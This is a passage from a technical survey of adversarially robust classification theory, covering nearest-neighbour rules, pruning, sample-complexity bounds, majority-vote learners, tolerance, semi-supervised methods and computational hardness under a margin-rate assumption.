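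They tested the prediction on two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. With r = 0.1 and no noise, the nearest-neighbour rule's robust accuracy approached 100% as the training set grew, while the histogram's approached 50%. A likely reason is that more examples allow smaller boxes, which leave more empty boxes close to the data.

These theorems describe the limit and don't give the number of examples needed. The cell count gives a number for nearest neighbours, but it grows exponentially with the dimension.

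### Noise and pruning

The guarantee for nearest neighbours fails when labels are noisy. Suppose every papaya is tasty with probability 0.9, whatever its softness. Then φ is zero at every distance, and a classifier that calls everything tasty has a robust risk of 10%. The nearest-neighbour rule has an ordinary error of 18%. But as the sample grows, examples with each label appear within r of every papaya. The adversary can then move the papaya onto an example with the wrong label, so the robust risk goes to 1.

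Voting among a fixed number k of neighbours only delays this, because some group of k neighbours near each papaya will eventually have a wrong majority. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the data have a density, the distance to the nearest change of label shrinks to zero as the sample grows, for every fixed k, wherever p(x) is continuous and strictly between 0 and 1.

They also show that, as n grows, a vote among the k nearest neighbours becomes as robust as the most accurate classifier if k is at least of order √(d·n·log n). For a million examples in ten dimensions, this is nearly 12,000 neighbours, before multiplying by the constant. They thought this was too many for practical use and left open whether k had to be so large. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's 2021 work on regions that adapt to the data requires only that k grow faster than log n.

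Fitting noise causes this problem for other learners too. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, study real-valued functions fitted to n noisy data points in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. With high probability, any function whose average squared error on the sample is c below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order c · n^(1/d). A learner that keeps fitting the noise as its sample grows must therefore produce ever steeper functions.

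Instead of relying on a large vote, a learner can first remove problematic examples. Wang and colleagues keep every example whose label matches a confident vote of its neighbours, as long as the votes at all examples within r of it agree. They then add as many other examples as they can while keeping differently labelled ones more than r apart, and apply the nearest-neighbour rule to the result. Their theorem states that this rule is robust at almost radius r around points in dense regions. This radius seems to be too large by a factor of two, because when two differently labelled examples are just over r apart, the rule's boundary is only about r/2 from each.

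In experiments by Wang and colleagues, this method did better than the plain rule at every radius tested on a two-dimensional synthetic dataset and on a dataset of abalones with seven measurements each. On 2,000 images of handwritten ones and sevens, with 784 pixels each, it did slightly worse under weak attacks and better only under strong ones. They attribute the difference to the number of examples relative to the dimension.

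*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) proposed a simpler version called adversarial pruning, which keeps the largest subset of the training set in which differently labelled examples are more than 2r apart. For a whole distribution, the smallest set that must be deleted to achieve this separation has probability B.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that, for general distributions, nearest neighbours trained on the pruned set approach a robust risk of B or lower at every radius below r. Pruning can therefore help even when labels are deterministic. In the earlier example of papayas crowded around the cut-off, the plain rule approaches the canonical classifier, whose robust risk is 14% at r = 0.01. The pruned rule gets down to about 10%, the lowest possible.

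Wang and colleagues had considered keeping the largest subset but rejected it as unstable even for large samples. For example, with the uniform papayas and r = 0.01, pruning opens a gap of 0.02 at a random position around 1/2, and the rule's boundary can end up anywhere from 0.49 to 0.51. The instability doesn't change the robust risk, which is 2% for all these boundaries, but it can raise the ordinary error by up to one percentage point.

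### Can a cleverer learner avoid the exponential?

The cell count gives only an upper bound on the data that one simple rule needs. But under PL alone, the amount of data any learner needs grows exponentially with the dimension, even without an adversary.

A distribution in ten dimensions shows this for φ(λ) = 2λ. It puts 92% of the probability on one corner of the unit cube and spreads the other 8% evenly over a grid of points spaced 0.04 apart, leaving out those within 1/2 of the corner. This distribution satisfies the assumption however we label the grid, because no differently labelled points are closer than 0.04, the grid points together have probability 0.08 = φ(0.04), and the corner has no neighbours within 1/2.

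If the labels are random, a learner can only guess the label of a grid point it has not seen. To get its expected error below 1%, it must see at least three quarters of the grid points on average. The grid has about 10^14 points and only 8% of the examples land on it, so this takes more than 10^15 examples. Any learner with fewer examples therefore has an expected error above 1% on at least one labelling of the grid.

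Ordinary learning is also infeasible in that example, so the difficulty does not come from requiring robustness. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, give a construction in which ordinary learning is trivial and only robust learning fails. Each of the first d − 1 coordinates of a data point is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so together they form a random corner of a cube. An arbitrary function g labels each corner +1 or −1. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a small number δ.

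The sign of the last coordinate gives the label, so a learner can classify perfectly without training. But an adversary with r = δ can set that coordinate to zero, leaving only the corner, and a learner that has not seen that corner in training can only guess the value of g there. A robust classifier does exist. It rounds the first d − 1 coordinates to the nearest corner and applies g, so no perturbation smaller than 1 changes its prediction.

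Prach and Lampert use 27 dimensions for a training set of a million examples. The cube then has 2^26 corners, about 67 million, and the sample covers at most 1.5% of them. Every learner's robust accuracy, averaged over all choices of g, is below 51%. For linear classifiers, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had found a gap between robust and ordinary learning that was proportional to d, but here the gap is exponential.

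These distributions are r-separated by a wide margin, because two points with different labels sit at different corners of the cube and so are at least 2 apart. If δ = 0.01, that is 200 times as far as the adversary can move a point. In terms of PL, φ(λ) = 0 for every λ up to 2, and B is zero for every radius below 1. When distance is the largest change in any coordinate, no two points of the cube are more than 2 apart, so the classes are as well separated as they could be. Even when PL holds in its strongest form, then, the benchmark error can be zero while the excess error stays near 1/2 for any sample that is small compared with 2^d.

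Learning becomes hard abruptly at r = δ. For any smaller radius, the sign of the last coordinate is a robust classifier, so learning is trivial again. Both cases have the same φ, so φ alone cannot determine whether learning is hard.

Prach and Lampert also give an upper bound for data in the unit cube when some classifier has zero robust risk at radius δ, with distance measured by the largest coordinate change. A sample of 37·⌈1/δ⌉^d examples, where ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up, is enough for the nearest-neighbour rule to have an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at radius δ/2. This is the cell bound with r = δ/2 and ρ = δ. The first term, φ(2δ), is zero because the classes are at least 2δ apart, and the constant 37 is 100/e rounded up. For images of 784 pixels and δ = 0.3, the formula gives more than 10^473 examples.

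Their experiments suggest that a milder form of the problem affects real images. They trained networks whose outputs provably cannot change faster than their inputs, which guarantees a radius around each input within which the prediction stays the same. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training set raised the guaranteed robust accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 by about five percentage points. The networks could reach almost perfect robust accuracy on the training images, so a lack of capacity does not explain their weak results on test images.

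CIFAR-10 also has something like the tiny last coordinate. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, which left only about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy on what remained. Much of this predictive signal is so faint that an adversary could erase it. The same mechanism is therefore probably at work in CIFAR-10, but this evidence doesn't show that robust learning there needs exponentially many examples.

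### Counting only the cells that contain data

The proof of the cell bound needs only N sets of diameter at most ρ that cover the data, so the cells don't have to fill the cube. If the data lie on a unit square inside ten-dimensional space, about 20,000 cells are enough. Then 740,000 examples again bring the second term to 1%, compared with 4 × 10^26 examples for the full cube. The adversary may still move points off the square in any direction, because the derivation uses only distances and z can be anywhere.

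If the training data lie on a flat sheet, moving a test point at right angles to the sheet doesn't change its nearest neighbour, because the move adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training example. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) reports a more general argument by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell that the nearest-neighbour rule is naturally robust in directions perpendicular to the surface on which the data lie. It also cites a proof by Amsaleg and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, the robustness of nearest neighbours is related to the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary locally.

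The amount of data needed depends on how many cells the data occupy at the scale ρ, which formal dimension does not quite capture. Prach and Lampert's data, for example, are a finite set of isolated points, which has dimension zero, but covering them with sets of diameter below 2 takes 2^(d−1) sets. In sufficiently large spaces, even unlimited data may not be enough. Hanneke, Kontorovich and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Bayes consistency in metric spaces*, point out that nearest-neighbour votes do not always converge to the lowest ordinary error in general metric spaces, and give a modified rule that does so wherever any learner can.

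Handwritten digits have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer ways, so nearest neighbours should do better on them than a count over the whole cube suggests. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), nearest neighbours correctly classified 78% of a set of perturbed digits that a robustly trained network always misclassified. The perturbations could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that limit an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can have a true robust accuracy much above 10%. The 78% therefore shows that the attack was weak against nearest neighbours, and is little evidence about their robust risk.

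## What does the assumption add when the hypothesis class is simple?

The cell bound for nearest neighbours required about 4 × 10^26 examples in ten dimensions, even though taste depended only on softness. If the boundary is known to be flat, a learner needs far fewer, because it can compete with the best linear classifier. By the 2026 results, the number of examples then grows in proportion to the VC dimension, which is 11 for linear classifiers in ten dimensions, instead of the number of cells. Those results hold for every distribution, so they don't need PL. With a simple class, PL helps by limiting the robust risk of the best classifier in the class, and it can reduce the number of labels the learner needs.

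### Why the learner may have to leave the class

A learner is proper if it always outputs a classifier from its class. Montasser and colleagues showed that every proper learner can fail on a class of VC dimension 1, built roughly as follows. The construction starts with 3m centers, all labeled 1, so far apart that the balls of radius r around them don't overlap. For every choice of m centers, the class contains one classifier. It outputs 0 at a single point in the ball around each chosen center and 1 everywhere else, and no two classifiers output 0 at the same point. Labeling two points in all four ways would require two classifiers that both output 0 at the same point, so the VC dimension is only 1.

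Suppose the data is uniform over 2m of the points. The class contains one classifier with zero robust risk, the one whose weak places surround the m points that never occur. But a learner with m examples has seen at most half of the points that do occur, and it can't distinguish the rest from the points that never occur. Whichever classifier it picks, on average at least m/2 of the weak places are next to points that do occur, so the average robust risk is at least 1/4. A larger sample doesn't help, because a single class can contain such a construction for every m.

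Every point here has label 1, so φ is zero at every distance. Even the strongest form of PL therefore doesn't prevent a proper learner from failing.

A learner that may output a classifier outside the class can solve this problem by majority vote. At most one of any three distinct classifiers in the class predicts 0 at any given point, so their majority vote predicts 1 everywhere and has zero robust risk.

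This problem rarely arises with common classes. In 2020, Ashtiani and colleagues proved that proper learning works if the margin areas of the classifiers also form a collection of finite VC dimension. The learner can then choose the classifier with the fewest robust mistakes on the training set, and it needs on the order of (v log v + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, where v is the sum of the two VC dimensions. For papaya cut-offs, the margin areas are intervals of length 2r, which have VC dimension 2, so v = 3. Linear classifiers with ordinary perturbation balls also meet the condition. In the counterexample, by contrast, the margin areas can pick out any m of the 3m points, so their VC dimension is at least m.

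Learning a linear classifier can still fail if the adversary's set of possible moves has a strange enough shape. In *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used patches on a sphere to construct sets of moves for which every proper learner fails on the class of linear classifiers whose boundary passes within some fixed distance of the origin. They consider these sets unlikely to matter in practice.

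### Voting over resamples

Montasser extended the voting idea to every class of finite VC dimension. The algorithm needs a robust fitter, meaning a procedure that takes some examples and returns a classifier from the class with the fewest robust mistakes on them. Given n training examples, it works as follows:

1. Pick a random number t between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t in the training set.
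3. Run the robust fitter on this resample.
4. Repeat these steps N times and output the majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

If some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, then with probability at least 1 − δ the vote's robust risk is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n.

To see why voting helps, suppose the adversary had to choose one place z for each point x before training. Robust learning would then be ordinary learning with each x replaced by its z. The fitter makes no mistakes on the training examples wherever the adversary moves them, so VC theory would bound its average error at these places by about d/n.

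Now let the committed z be the point near x where a classifier trained on a random sample is most likely to be wrong. The bound still applies, so for most x only a small fraction of the possible classifiers are wrong even at this z. An adversary facing a single classifier can search for a point near x where that classifier is wrong. To defeat the vote, it must find a point near x where at least half of the classifiers are wrong, and for most x no such point exists.

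This argument uses many independent samples, but the learner has only one, so it resamples that one instead. Hanneke and Shaeiri give a short proof for their version, binomial bagging, which keeps each of the m training examples with probability 1/2 and, in its exact form, takes the vote over all 2^m subsets. In the proof, let q be the number of training examples that the vote would get wrong if it were trained without them, and for each one fix a reachable point where the vote fails.

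At least half of the subsets that omit such an example give a classifier that is wrong at its place, so at least 1/16 of all subsets give classifiers that are wrong at q/5 or more of the places. Subsets that include such an example always give a classifier that is right at its place, so a classifier that is wrong at s places must come from a subset that omits all s examples. At most 2^(m−s) subsets do so. Any one pattern of q/5 or more mistakes can therefore come from at most 2^(m−q/5) subsets.

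If q is at least d, a class of VC dimension d allows at most (eq/d)^d patterns of mistakes on q places. Combining the two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/d)^d,

which is impossible if q is more than 60d. So the vote gets at most 60d of the m left-out examples wrong, and its expected robust risk after m − 1 examples is at most 60d/m. In ten dimensions, if some linear classifier has zero robust risk, about 66,000 examples are enough for an expected robust risk of 1%.

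A real learner can't run the fitter on every subset. Montasser's algorithm runs it N times, where N is of order d* + log(1/δ) and d* is the dual VC dimension, the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every pattern of answers occurs on some input. For linear classifiers d* is about d, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 when d = 10.

Montasser proved that this many runs can be unavoidable. For some classes, any learner that can access the class only through the fitter, and runs it fewer than d* times, fails on some distribution. Its robust risk is above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many examples it has. The few classifiers it obtains always agree on some pair of points that need different labels. In ordinary learning, though, a vote of three classifiers is enough for the best possible rate. The proof uses specially designed sets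 of moves instead of balls, so it doesn't show that this many runs are needed against the usual adversary.

Sometimes a majority vote of classifiers in the class is itself in the class. For example, a majority vote of papaya cut-offs is the median cut-off. Hanneke and Shaeiri measure how closely a class can match its own majority votes by a number k such that, for any vote, some classifier in the class agrees with the majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of the voters dissent. If k is finite, a proper learner needs on the order of (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable case.

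In the agnostic case, Montasser first finds the largest part of the training set that some classifier fits robustly, then combines many runs of bagging on that part. This gives an excess error of order √((d·log²n + log(1/δ))/n). Hanneke and Shaeiri removed the log²n factor by averaging the classifiers' answers and using separate examples to learn how large the average must be to predict the label 1. The excess error of their method is also smaller when the benchmark error B is small.

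### A small margin rate speeds up learning

PL can make B small. Suppose that labels are deterministic and the class contains the canonical classifier, so that B is at most Φ(r). Writing D for d + log(1/δ), Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound then gives

robust risk ≤ Φ(r) + C · ( √( Φ(r) · D / m ) + D / m ).

This is a direct substitution, not a published theorem about PL.

If the classes are at least 2r apart, Φ(r) is zero and only the last term remains, so reaching an excess of ε takes about D/ε examples, ignoring constants. If Φ(r) is positive, the square-root term eventually dominates and the number is about Φ(r)·D/ε². For ε = 0.01, the learner needs roughly 100D examples with a hard margin, 400D when Φ(r) = 0.04, and 10,000D when nothing is known about B. A small margin rate therefore provides much of the benefit of a hard margin. If the robust risk only needs to be within some constant multiple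 of Φ(r), D/Φ(r) examples are enough.

Some distributions require the slower rate even when their labels are deterministic. Suppose two kinds of papaya have opposite labels and differ in softness by less than r. One makes up 4.1% of the market and the other 3.9%, while all the other papayas are alike and far from these two. Every classifier fails on at least one of the two kinds, so the best robust classifier gives both the label of the more common kind.

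A sample of about 140 papayas contains both kinds with probability above 99%, and the learner then knows every label. But finding out which kind is more common takes far more papayas. Even among 20,000, the expected difference between the two counts is only 40, about the same as its random variation. An adversary can thus make close points with opposite labels act much like label noise. Choosing the wrong kind adds only 0.2 percentage points of error here, but these errors add up in a class that requires many such choices, which produces the square-root term.

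Not every distribution behaves this way. For the uniform papayas, the excess soon falls to exactly zero.

PL does not help if the class is a poor match for the labels. In the earlier example of a disc of radius 1/4 in the unit square, Φ(0.01) is about 3%. For any straight line that crosses the disc, at least half of its length within the square lies outside the disc, so no linear classifier can do better than one that predicts 0 everywhere. That classifier is wrong on the whole disc, which makes up 19.6% of the data. The benchmark error among linear classifiers is therefore 19.6% at every perturbation radius, and PL gives no useful information about it.

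### Competing at a slightly larger radius

The radius r is often a rough guess, so requiring the learner to match the best classifier at exactly that radius may be pointless. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2023) therefore relaxes the goal. The adversary can still move points by at most r, but the learner only has to compete with the lowest robust risk in the class at radius (1 + γ)r, for some tolerance γ > 0.

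PL limits how much tolerance raises the benchmark. For uniform papayas with a cut-off at 1/2, the benchmark rises from 2r to 2(1 + γ)r, an increase of 2γr. With r = 0.02 and γ = 0.1, it rises from 4% to 4.4%. In general, if the class contains the canonical classifier and Φ(r) is at most K·r for every r, the tolerant benchmark is at most K(1 + γ)r.

Without such a bound, even a small tolerance can make a guarantee much weaker. Suppose two equally likely points with different labels are 2.1r apart. A classifier can have zero robust risk at radius r, but every classifier has a robust risk of at least 1/2 at radius 1.1r. A guarantee with γ = 0.1 then ensures no better performance than guessing.

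The weaker goal let Ashtiani and colleagues analyse methods that practitioners already use. One of them trains an ordinary learner on randomly perturbed examples, then smooths the result by giving each point the majority label of its surroundings. They proved that this method works with tolerance when the class contains a classifier with zero robust risk at the larger radius, and that it can fail without tolerance. The number of examples in their bound grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, but a more complicated method in the same paper avoids this.

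*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives a simpler method that also avoids it. The method runs the robust fitter once at radius (1 + γ)r, then gives each point z the fitted classifier's majority label over the ball of radius γr around z.

Suppose this smoothed classifier is wrong at some z within r of x. The fitted classifier is then wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. That ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around x and fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^p of it, where p is the dimension. The mistakes therefore cover a noticeable part of the larger ball, and a finite set of test places, chosen in advance, is sure to include one of them. This lets the proof treat the adversary as if it had only finitely many moves. Only the logarithm of their number affects the sample size, which is of order

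( d · (log d + p · log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ) ) / ε,

up to further logarithmic factors. For images with 784 pixels and γ = 0.1, the term p · log(1 + 1/γ) is about 1,900.

The 2026 results removed this factor. Montasser points out that order d/ε samples are now enough without tolerance, and this bound doesn't depend on γ or the dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem does the same for the agnostic case. Tolerance therefore no longer improves the known sample bounds, but it still raises the benchmark from 2r to 2(1 + γ)r in the papaya example.

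The assumption keeps the method simple. The learner runs the fitter once and smooths the result, instead of taking a vote that may need d* runs. The final classifier also stays close to a member of the class.

Ashtiani and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that every proper learner fails for some class of VC dimension 1, even with tolerance and Euclidean balls. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that a tolerant proper learner succeeds for "regular" classes, in which every point lies inside some ball on which the classifier gives a single label. This condition rules out isolated weak points like those in the counterexample.

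### Robustness from unlabelled data

A learner can look for classifiers with small margin areas using only unlabeled data, which usually costs less than labeled data. Ashtiani and colleagues (2020) studied how much unlabeled data can help in this way.

Learning from both labelled and unlabelled data works well when some classifier in the class has zero robust risk. The learner keeps the classifiers that fit every labelled example and discards any whose margin area contains an unlabelled point. With enough data of both kinds, every remaining classifier has error at most ε and a margin area of probability at most ε, so its robust risk is at most 2ε.

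In the example of firm and soft papayas with r = 0.1, labelled examples narrow the cut-off to between the softest firm papaya and the firmest soft one in the sample. Unlabelled papayas then rule out cut-offs too close to either group. The learner needs on the order of d/ε labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, and the number of unlabelled examples it needs depends on the VC dimension of the margin areas.

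If no classifier in the class has zero robust risk, error and margin area may not be enough to choose between classifiers. Ashtiani and colleagues give an example with seven points and two classifiers, each with an error of 1/3 and a margin area of probability 1/3. For one classifier, the error set and the margin area coincide, so the robust risk is 1/3. For the other, they overlap only in part, and the robust risk is 1/2. A second distribution switches the two robust risks but leaves the errors and the margin-area probabilities unchanged, so a learner given only those values can't determine which classifier is better. The difficulty remains even if one classifier in the class has no errors and another has an empty margin area.

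Suppose again that labels are deterministic and the class contains the canonical classifier. PL then allows a useful compromise, in which the learner tries to do about as well as the canonical classifier instead of looking for the best robust one. This follows from a short argument and isn't a theorem in that paper.

Enough labelled examples ensure that every classifier that fits them has error at most ε. Among these, the learner chooses the one with the smallest margin area on an unlabelled sample. If the sample estimates every margin area to within ε, the chosen one has probability at most Φ(r) + 2ε, because the canonical classifier was also available. Its robust risk is therefore at most

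Φ(r) + 3ε.

The number of labelled examples is still of order d/ε, up to logarithmic factors, even though Φ(r) is positive. Estimating the margin areas is harder and takes on the order of 1/ε² unlabelled points.

Suppose the softness x of papayas has density 4|x − 1/2| on [0, 1] and the true cut-off is 0.5. With r = 0.01, only 0.04% of papayas lie within r of the true cut-off, while 0.24% lie within r of a cut-off at 0.53. Only 0.18% lie between the two cut-offs, so a learner may need more than 500 labelled papayas before it sees one that rules out 0.53. A learner that assumes few papayas lie near the true cut-off can use unlabelled papayas to favour 0.5 over 0.53. If softness is uniform, equally many papayas lie near each cut-off, and unlabelled data don't help.

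### How few labels are enough?

Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, further reduced the number of labels by using what we can call the robust dimension. This is the largest number of points for which the class can produce every labelling while giving each point's whole ball a single label. It is never larger than the VC dimension, and it can be zero when the VC dimension is infinite.

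For linear classifiers on a ball of radius 1, the robust dimension is of order 1/r². At r = 0.1 this is about 100, regardless of the number of coordinates. The ordinary VC dimension is one more than the number of coordinates, so it is 785 for images with 784 pixels.

If some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, the number of labelled examples only has to grow in proportion to the robust dimension, up to logarithmic factors. The learner works in two stages:

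1. It uses the labelled examples to find a classifier with ordinary error at most ε/3. During this search, it counts a candidate as wrong at any point whose ball the candidate doesn't label uniformly.
2. It uses this classifier to label a large unlabelled sample, and trains a robust learner on the result.

The first classifier may be easy to attack. But the class contains a classifier with zero robust risk on the true labels, and this classifier has robust risk at most ε/3 on the new labels, since at most that fraction are wrong. The robust learner adds at most ε/3, and going back to the true labels adds at most another ε/3, for a total of at most ε.

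The unlabelled sample must be as large as the labelled sample a robust learner would otherwise need. In 2022 the best bound on this size could be exponential in d. Using Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner in the second stage reduces the bound to order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, because the benchmark error on the new labels is at most ε/3 and their bound is nearly as good as in the realizable case.

The guarantee is weaker when the lowest robust risk in the class, B, is positive. The method of Attias and colleagues then reaches a robust risk of 3B + ε, with a number of labels governed by the robust dimension. They prove that no method can in general guarantee a factor below 3/2 with so few labels, and that reaching B + ε can require many more. If the class contains the canonical classifier, PL gives a bound of 3Φ(r) + ε, which is 12% plus ε for a margin rate of 4%. At the same margin rate, choosing the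 classifier with the smallest margin area reaches 4% plus 3ε but needs more labels.

### Spreading labels to nearby points

Under PL, a learner can also label the unlabelled sample without using the hypothesis class, by copying labels from a few labelled examples to their neighbours. The two-stage learner from 2011 does this with the nearest-neighbour rule, and the active-learning procedure PLAL does it within clusters. Attias and colleagues remark that their method resembles the 2011 one.

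The guarantees for these earlier methods cover ordinary error, so a robust version needs its own proof. For the two-stage learner, the argument that Attias and colleagues use carries over. Suppose the nearest-neighbour rule labels a fraction β of points wrongly. Changing the labels of that fraction raises the robust risk of any classifier by at most β, so the best classifier in the class has robust risk at most B + β on the spread labels. A robust learner trained on enough of these labels comes within ε of that. Returning to the true labels costs at most another β, so

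robust risk ≤ B + 2β + ε.

By the cell bound from the previous section, the expected value of β after m labelled examples is at most φ(ρ) + N/(e·m).

If the papayas are uniform in softness and weight, and r = ρ = 0.01, there are about 20,000 cells, as before, and 740,000 labelled papayas bring the expected value of β down to at most 3%. With linear classifiers, B is 2%, so the bound is 8% plus ε. A robust learner could do better with far fewer labels, because linear classifiers in the plane have VC dimension 3.

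Spreading can save labels when the class is more complex than the data. If the learner trains a neural network with a VC dimension of ten million on the same papayas, the number of labels needed still depends on the 20,000 cells, and only the number of unlabelled papayas has to grow with the VC dimension. However, spreading adds the extra 2β to the robust risk.

PLAL poses an additional difficulty because the theorems on bagging require independent labelled examples, and PLAL chooses labels by looking at the whole sample, which makes the examples dependent. A learner that minimises robust mistakes avoids this problem if the class and its margin areas both have finite VC dimension. Wrong labels on a fraction β of the sample change every classifier's fraction of robust mistakes by at most β, whichever points they fall on, so the loss is again at most 2β.

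## Does the assumption make robust learning computationally feasible?

Theorists usually call a problem feasible if some algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the dimension d. A learner can need few examples and still take longer than that. The bagging algorithms need only on the order of d/ε examples when some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, but they rely on a robust fitter, which may have to search through exponentially many candidates to find the classifier with the fewest robust mistakes.

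### Few examples, but no fast algorithm

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a problem in which a small sample is enough to identify a robust classifier, but a broad family of algorithms needs exponential time to find it.

The construction starts with two distributions on the real line whose first m moments match those of a standard normal distribution. Almost all of the first distribution lies in one set of short intervals, almost all of the second lies in another, and the two sets are a distance of order 1/√m apart. In d dimensions, points of class 0 follow the first distribution along each of k hidden, mutually perpendicular directions, and points of class 1 follow the second. In all other directions, both classes are ordinary Gaussian noise.

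Someone who knows the hidden directions can classify a point by checking which intervals most of its k hidden coordinates fall in. An adversary has to change many coordinates at once to fool this rule, and Bubeck and colleagues can choose k and m to make the rule robust at any fixed radius. The learner doesn't know the directions, but on the order of d examples are enough to identify them among exponentially many candidates. The obvious way to do this is to try every candidate.

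As in Prach and Lampert's construction, an extra coordinate makes ordinary learning trivial, but the adversary can erase it. Here the learner has enough data to learn robustly, which it lacked in their construction, but not enough computing time.

The hardness proof covers statistical-query algorithms, which have no access to individual examples. Each query returns the average of a chosen function over the data, correct to within a set tolerance. Logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent can all work this way. Each query can distinguish the data from pure Gaussian noise for only a tiny fraction of the possible hidden directions, so the algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise. Nearest-neighbour rules are not statistical-query algorithms, but Bubeck and colleagues expect them to fail too, because a point's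 distances to the two classes have almost the same distribution.

PL does not remove this difficulty. If we cut off the tails of both classes, which have exponentially small probability, the classes are a fixed distance apart and φ is zero up to that distance. The cut barely changes any average, so the problem stays hard for queries with slightly less precise answers. (This step is a short deduction that is not in the paper.) So even a hard margin doesn't make robust learning feasible for these algorithms if the inputs can have any distribution.

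### Classifiers with a small boundary

The picture changes if the inputs are known to be Gaussian. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, say that a classifier has boundary profile K if, for every r > 0,

Pr over x [ x lies within r of the classifier's boundary ] ≤ K · r.

Lange and colleagues call the left side the boundary volume, which is the probability of the classifier's margin area. For the canonical classifier, this is the margin rate, so the condition becomes Φ(r) ≤ K · r. They do not connect their condition to PL, but in their setting the two coincide when labels are deterministic. The support of a Gaussian distribution is the whole space, so Φ(r) = φ(r), and the canonical classifier has boundary profile K exactly when φ(λ) ≤ K · λ for every λ.

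A halfspace is a linear classifier that labels points by their side of a flat boundary. If the inputs are standard Gaussian and the boundary passes through the origin, a point lies within r of it when one standard normal coordinate falls between −r and r, which has probability at most 2r/√(2π), or about 0.8r. So K is about 0.8, and at r = 0.05 the boundary volume is about 4%. By a classical theorem, no classifier that splits Gaussian data into equal halves has a smaller boundary volume than such a halfspace. Two equally common classes therefore can't have a hard margin under Gaussian inputs, and a linear φ is the best we can expect.

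The theorem takes K ≥ 1 and r ≤ 1/K, and it allows any labels. Let opt_K be the lowest ordinary error of any classifier with boundary profile at most K. With high probability, the algorithm outputs a classifier h with

ordinary error ≤ opt_K + ε and boundary volume ≤ C · K · r,

where C is a fixed constant. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its running time is d raised to the power

K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴.

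If K · r is at most about ε, the exponent is of order K²/ε². Since r is at most 1/K, the exponent is never larger than order K²/ε⁴.

VC theory gives no guarantee for this class because its VC dimension is infinite, even with K = 1. Classifiers in the class can take any combination of labels on any finite set of points far from the origin, where data almost never fall, with a tiny ball around each point. For fixed K and ε, the theorem still bounds both the running time and the number of examples by a power of d.

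Robust risk is at most ordinary error plus boundary volume. Setting ε = K · r gives

robust risk ≤ opt_K + C′ · K · r

for another constant C′, in time d raised to a power of order 1/r², again up to logarithmic factors. If labels are deterministic and φ(λ) ≤ K · λ, then opt_K is zero. The learner's robust risk is then within a constant factor of K · r, which is what PL guarantees for the canonical classifier. Unlike the bagging algorithms, this one need not approach the benchmark error B, because the boundary term does not shrink as ε does.

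### Why ordinary polynomial regression can be fragile

The algorithm builds on a 2008 method by Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio. It fits a polynomial p of degree k to minimise the average of |p(x) − y|, then predicts 1 wherever p exceeds a threshold. For fixed k, p has on the order of d^k coefficients, so the degree determines the running time.

Also in 2008, Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio showed that the degree needed depends on the size of the boundary, measured by its Gaussian surface area Γ. This is the rate at which the boundary volume grows as r increases from zero. They proved that a degree of order Γ²/ε⁴ is enough. Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026) reduced this to about Γ²/ε² in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*. A classifier with boundary profile K has Gaussian surface area at most K.

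To see where the K² comes from, suppose we blur a classifier by averaging its labels over random noise of size σ. Blurring changes the output little except near the boundary, so the average change is of order K · σ. A polynomial of degree about 1/σ², up to logarithmic factors, can closely approximate the blurred function. Choosing σ = ε/K keeps the error near ε and gives a degree of about K²/ε².

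A small boundary thus makes accurate learning fast, but it doesn't ensure that the learned classifier also has a small boundary. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that outputs the sign of the product of many coordinates, which is the Gaussian version of the earlier cube example. Each coordinate lies within 0.01 of zero with probability 0.8%, so with 100 coordinates, about 55% of points have at least one that an adversary with r = 0.01 can push across zero. For ε = 0.1, regression already uses polynomials of degree around 100, so it doesn't rule out a boundary like this, even when the target is a single halfspace.

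### Adding a coordinate for distance

We could try to prevent this by limiting how much p varies near a typical point. Random rounding explains why that would work. Suppose p(x) = 0.9, the true label is 1, and we draw the threshold uniformly between 0 and 1. The prediction is wrong only if the threshold is above 0.9, which has probability 10%. If an adversary can move p(x) anywhere between 0.85 and 0.92, the prediction can change only if the threshold falls in that range, which has probability 7%. On average over thresholds, then, the classifier's error is the average of |p(x) − y|, and its boundary volume is the average range of p within distance r. (Values of p outside 0 to 1 are first clipped to that interval.)

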